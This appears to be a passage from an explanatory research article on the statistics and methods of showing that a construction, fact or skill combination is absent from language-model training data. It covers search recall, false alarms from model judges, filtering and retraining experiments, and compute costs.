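probability that it is present = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

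| Chance that the search would find it (d) | Probability that it is present after an empty search, if p was 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 30% | 41% |

For an exact string in a complete index, d, the share of genuine examples that the search finds, is practically 100%. For a combination, researchers have to estimate d by finding genuine examples another way and checking how many the search would have missed.

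Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, needed such an estimate because they wanted to delete a rare English construction from a corpus of 100 million words. The construction puts an article and an adjective before a number, as in "a beautiful five days" instead of the more common "five beautiful days". They wrote a strict search pattern for it and a much looser one that would match almost every genuine case but also a lot of irrelevant text. They labelled examples from the looser search by hand and used them to improve the strict pattern, which found 17 of the 18 genuine cases in the last set of examples.

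The pattern's success rate was 94%, but this was measured on only 18 cases, so the 95% confidence interval extends down to 73%. The pattern found 2,448 cases in the corpus. At 94% it would have missed about 140 more, and at 73% about 900. Misra and Mahowald allowed for 300, which they call conservatively high, but 18 examples are too few to support that description.

Reading a random sample of the text left after filtering is an even weaker check when the construction is rare. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes filters for two constructions that deliberately remove too much, followed by a manual check of a random sample of the remaining text. The filters removed 0.22% and 0.067% of sentences. At the lower rate, a sample of 1,000 sentences from the unfiltered corpus would contain no examples about half the time (0.99933¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.51), so a check of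 that size couldn't reliably distinguish a perfect filter from no filter. A reader would need about 4,500 sentences from the unfiltered corpus to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example.

### Five million false alarms

Suppose a language model looks for a combination of skills in the roughly 50 billion short passages in RedPajama and wrongly reports it in only 1 of every 10,000:

50 billion × 1/10,000 = 5 million false hits

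At one minute per passage, a person would need about 40 years of full-time work to check every passage the model flags. If 1,000 passages in the corpus really contain the combination and the model flags 80% of them, the reviewer would find one for about every 6,000 passages read. Treating every flagged passage as genuine would avoid this work, but then almost no combination would count as absent.

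A second judge with the same error rates would reduce the 5 million false hits to 500 if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. It would also reject a fifth of the remaining genuine passages, so the researcher would see only 640 of the original 1,000. But the two judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because different language models often mislabel the same passages as ironic.

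An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is also optimistic. The first judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates, although those pairs were harder to judge than random passages would be. Even recognising a broad topic is difficult. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a program to find medical documents so that they could leave them out of a model's training data. It had an F1 score of 0.941, which combines two measures:

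F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are medical, and recall is the share of medical documents that the program flags. If the two are equal, about 6% of the flagged documents were not medical, and the program missed about 6% of the medical documents. Deciding whether a page is about medicine should be much easier than deciding whether it combines a red herring with a statistical syllogism.

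Relevant text can also appear in documents about something else. When Rathi and Radford removed medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases from all documents, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. The model trained without medical documents had apparently learned a lot of medicine from pages that weren't mainly medical.

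Researchers often start with a filter that takes little compute, so that the judge has less text to process. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove documents that mix English with French, German or Spanish. A program estimated the language of each sentence and selected the 5% of documents with a noticeable mixture. A language model then confirmed that about 2% of the corpus was bilingual.

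The filter cut the judge's reading by 95%, but the judge couldn't correct anything the filter missed. The filter's formula counts a page that is 1% French as English, so a 1,000-word article can include a ten-word French sentence and its translation and stay in the corpus. Such fragments may matter. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in them.

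False alarms do much less harm when the aim is to remove text before training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues deleted every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, 8.42% of the total. They accepted unnecessary deletions in order to miss less. In a later training stage, a second program cleared nearly half of the documents the list had flagged, so many of the pretraining deletions were probably unnecessary. But nobody had to review them, and the models' general abilities did not suffer. Only someone training a new model can do this, because a researcher testing a finished model cannot change the data it was trained on.

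### Close relatives of a missing combination

Even a perfect search for a combination can miss the text that helps a model most. A combination of five skills contains 25 smaller ones: ten pairs, ten sets of three and five sets of four. All 25 could be common in a corpus that doesn't contain the full set. The corpus could also contain something that looks different but works in much the same way.

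Misra and Mahowald's results show how much such relatives can help. After deleting the 2,448 cases, they trained small models on the rest of the corpus and tested them on 2,027 new phrases. A model passed on a phrase if it scored the correct version above all four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would pass (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the time, and models trained without the construction still passed 47% of the time.

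The search had probably missed some cases, so Misra and Mahowald checked whether these could explain the result. They replaced 300 of the known cases with a scrambled form, such as "five beautiful a days", which hardly affected the scores. In another version, they scrambled all 2,448 known cases in the corpus, yet the models scored only 37% on the scrambled form. A few hundred missed cases are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the 47%, even if the true number was closer to 900 than 300.

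A better explanation is that the models learned from related constructions. In "a few days", the article "a" comes before a plural noun. In "six months is a long time", a plural measurement takes a singular verb. Both treat several things as a single quantity, as "a beautiful five days" does. The corpus contains 62,744 examples of these two constructions, about 26 times as many as it has of the rare one.

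When Misra and Mahowald removed these examples too, the models gave the missing construction a clearly lower score, based on this formula:

score = log [probability given the context ÷ probability from word frequencies alone] ÷ length of the phrase

Removing nine times as many random sentences had a smaller effect, so the loss of text can't account for the drop. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look more like the missing construction, made almost no difference. Surface resemblance was evidently a poor guide to what the models learned from. But this part of the study measured only the probability of correct phrases, so it doesn't show how much of the 47% came from the related constructions.

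*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also reports that removing a construction usually has little effect on a model's judgements of grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that models learn from in such cases. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself", in models trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Their method, called an influence function, estimates how much a model's preference for correct grammar would change if one training sentence counted for slightly more. They did this in four steps:

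1. They ranked all the training sentences by their influence on one phenomenon.
2. They set aside the direct examples of that phenomenon, using handwritten rules.
3. They deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.
4. They retrained the model and tested it on new sentence pairs.

Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and in all five models tested. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Deleting the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less, so a keyword search would not have found the most useful text. The influential sentences were much more likely than random ones to share part of the phenomenon's grammatical structure.

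For 14 of the 15 phenomena, direct examples made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the full ranking. A researcher who searched only for direct examples would therefore have missed most of the influential sentences. The largest differences, up to 44 points, are less reliable than the median because they generally came from phenomena that the models had barely learned.

Chess allows a cleaner test because a computer can recognise a check without error. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on games in which no check ever occurs, and replayed the games to confirm this. When these models were first shown a check, their top-ranked legal reply was the player's actual move 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

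This result is limited because it only compares legal replies with one another, and a player who has never heard of check can still tell a good move from a bad one. Marosi and Antal therefore also used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model passed a pair if it chose the legal move in both positions. Always preferring the same move would fail every pair, and random guessing would pass a quarter of them. The models trained on games without checks passed 65–78% of the pairs, compared with 93–97% for models trained on ordinary games.

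The models had learned part of the rule about check without any examples of it. One likely source is the related rule against moves that expose the player's own king, which also applies when the king isn't in check. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal stopped models from learning to predict moves in positions where this rule mattered. This reduced the estimated contribution of the rest of the games by 63%, compared with 19% and 33% for two random removals.

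However, similar examples don't always help a model. Marosi and Antal gave one of the models 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. The probability it assigned to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% for other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with invented words in which models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones. Finding a similar example in the corpus therefore shows that a model could have learned from it, but only an experiment can show whether it did.

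### Testing without proof of absence

Researchers can test whether a model relies on earlier exposure to a combination by varying that exposure and measuring the effect. The combination doesn't need to be completely absent from the training data.

The easiest approach is to compare common combinations with rare ones, as Ross and colleagues did with adjectives and nouns. It takes only a search and a set of test questions. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports a similar comparison for translation, in which words that appeared near their translations in the training data were more likely to be translated correctly than words that didn't. Such comparisons can mislead because the two groups can differ in other ways. For example, a word with one obvious translation is easier to translate, and it may also be more likely to appear in a bilingual glossary.

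Random assignment removes the need to find every existing copy of a text. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a corpus, choosing at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched these texts. Any copies they missed were equally likely to belong to a text in any of the groups. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of insertions led to weaker memorisation in the larger corpus.

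Inserting passages about homemade cats in this way would measure only the effect of additional exposure. If the corpus already contained a thousand such passages, 16 more might change nothing. Finding no effect could mean that the model can handle the combination without any exposure, or that it had already seen plenty of examples.

Removing text and retraining addresses this problem more directly. Shao and colleagues trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on 143 billion tokens, with and without the bilingual documents. They then put back either the documents that contained translations or those that mixed languages without translating. The table shows the models' average BLEU scores for translation, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

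| Training data | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| No bilingual documents except those with translations | 20.2 |
| No bilingual documents except those that mix languages without translating | 12.4 |

Documents with translations made up only about 0.3% of the corpus but accounted for most of the difference. Removing all bilingual documents lowered scores on cross-lingual questions by about 10% and changed scores on understanding and reasoning by no more than 4%. These comparisons hold even if the filter missed some bilingual text. But we can't tell from them how well a model would translate with no bilingual text, because the score of 9.8 may be partly due to fragments the filter missed.

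Removing too much text creates a different problem, because the model may no longer learn about the separate parts of a combination. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) studied facts that link two names, such as France and Paris. They replaced documents that contained both names and retrained OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than that of a program that always gave the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models stopped learning the facts completely. But this changed 17–44% of the documents and left none that mentioned either name, so the models could hardly have learned a fact linking the two.

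Nadkarni and colleagues saved a lot of computation by restarting from saved copies of the models and repeating only 150 to 500 training steps. But the models had already trained on earlier documents, which could have contained both names, so the facts they still learned don't prove that they could learn them without any co-occurrence. Repeating the same training also gave slightly different results each time, so the researchers ran each version five times. This variation could easily hide a small effect.

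Retraining from scratch avoids exposure from earlier documents, but it takes far more computation. Each of Shao and colleagues' 12 models took about 6,144 hours on an A100, a processor used for AI training. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. At the same efficiency, the largest *Hubble* model would take about 127,000 hours. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest Olmo 3, would take about 6 million hours, or more than eight months on 1,000 processors. That would be enough for only a single test of one kind of text.

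Most researchers will therefore have to use smaller models, which may understate how much stronger models depend on direct examples. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text put larger models at a greater disadvantage, and Marosi and Antal found that the disadvantage from missing chess examples grew as models improved.

Stronger models also need less data to learn what was filtered out of their training data. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion parameters on web text after removing about 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on all the documents. When they restored the documents, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy. A few passages that a search misses could therefore affect a strong model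 more than the small models that researchers can afford to retrain.
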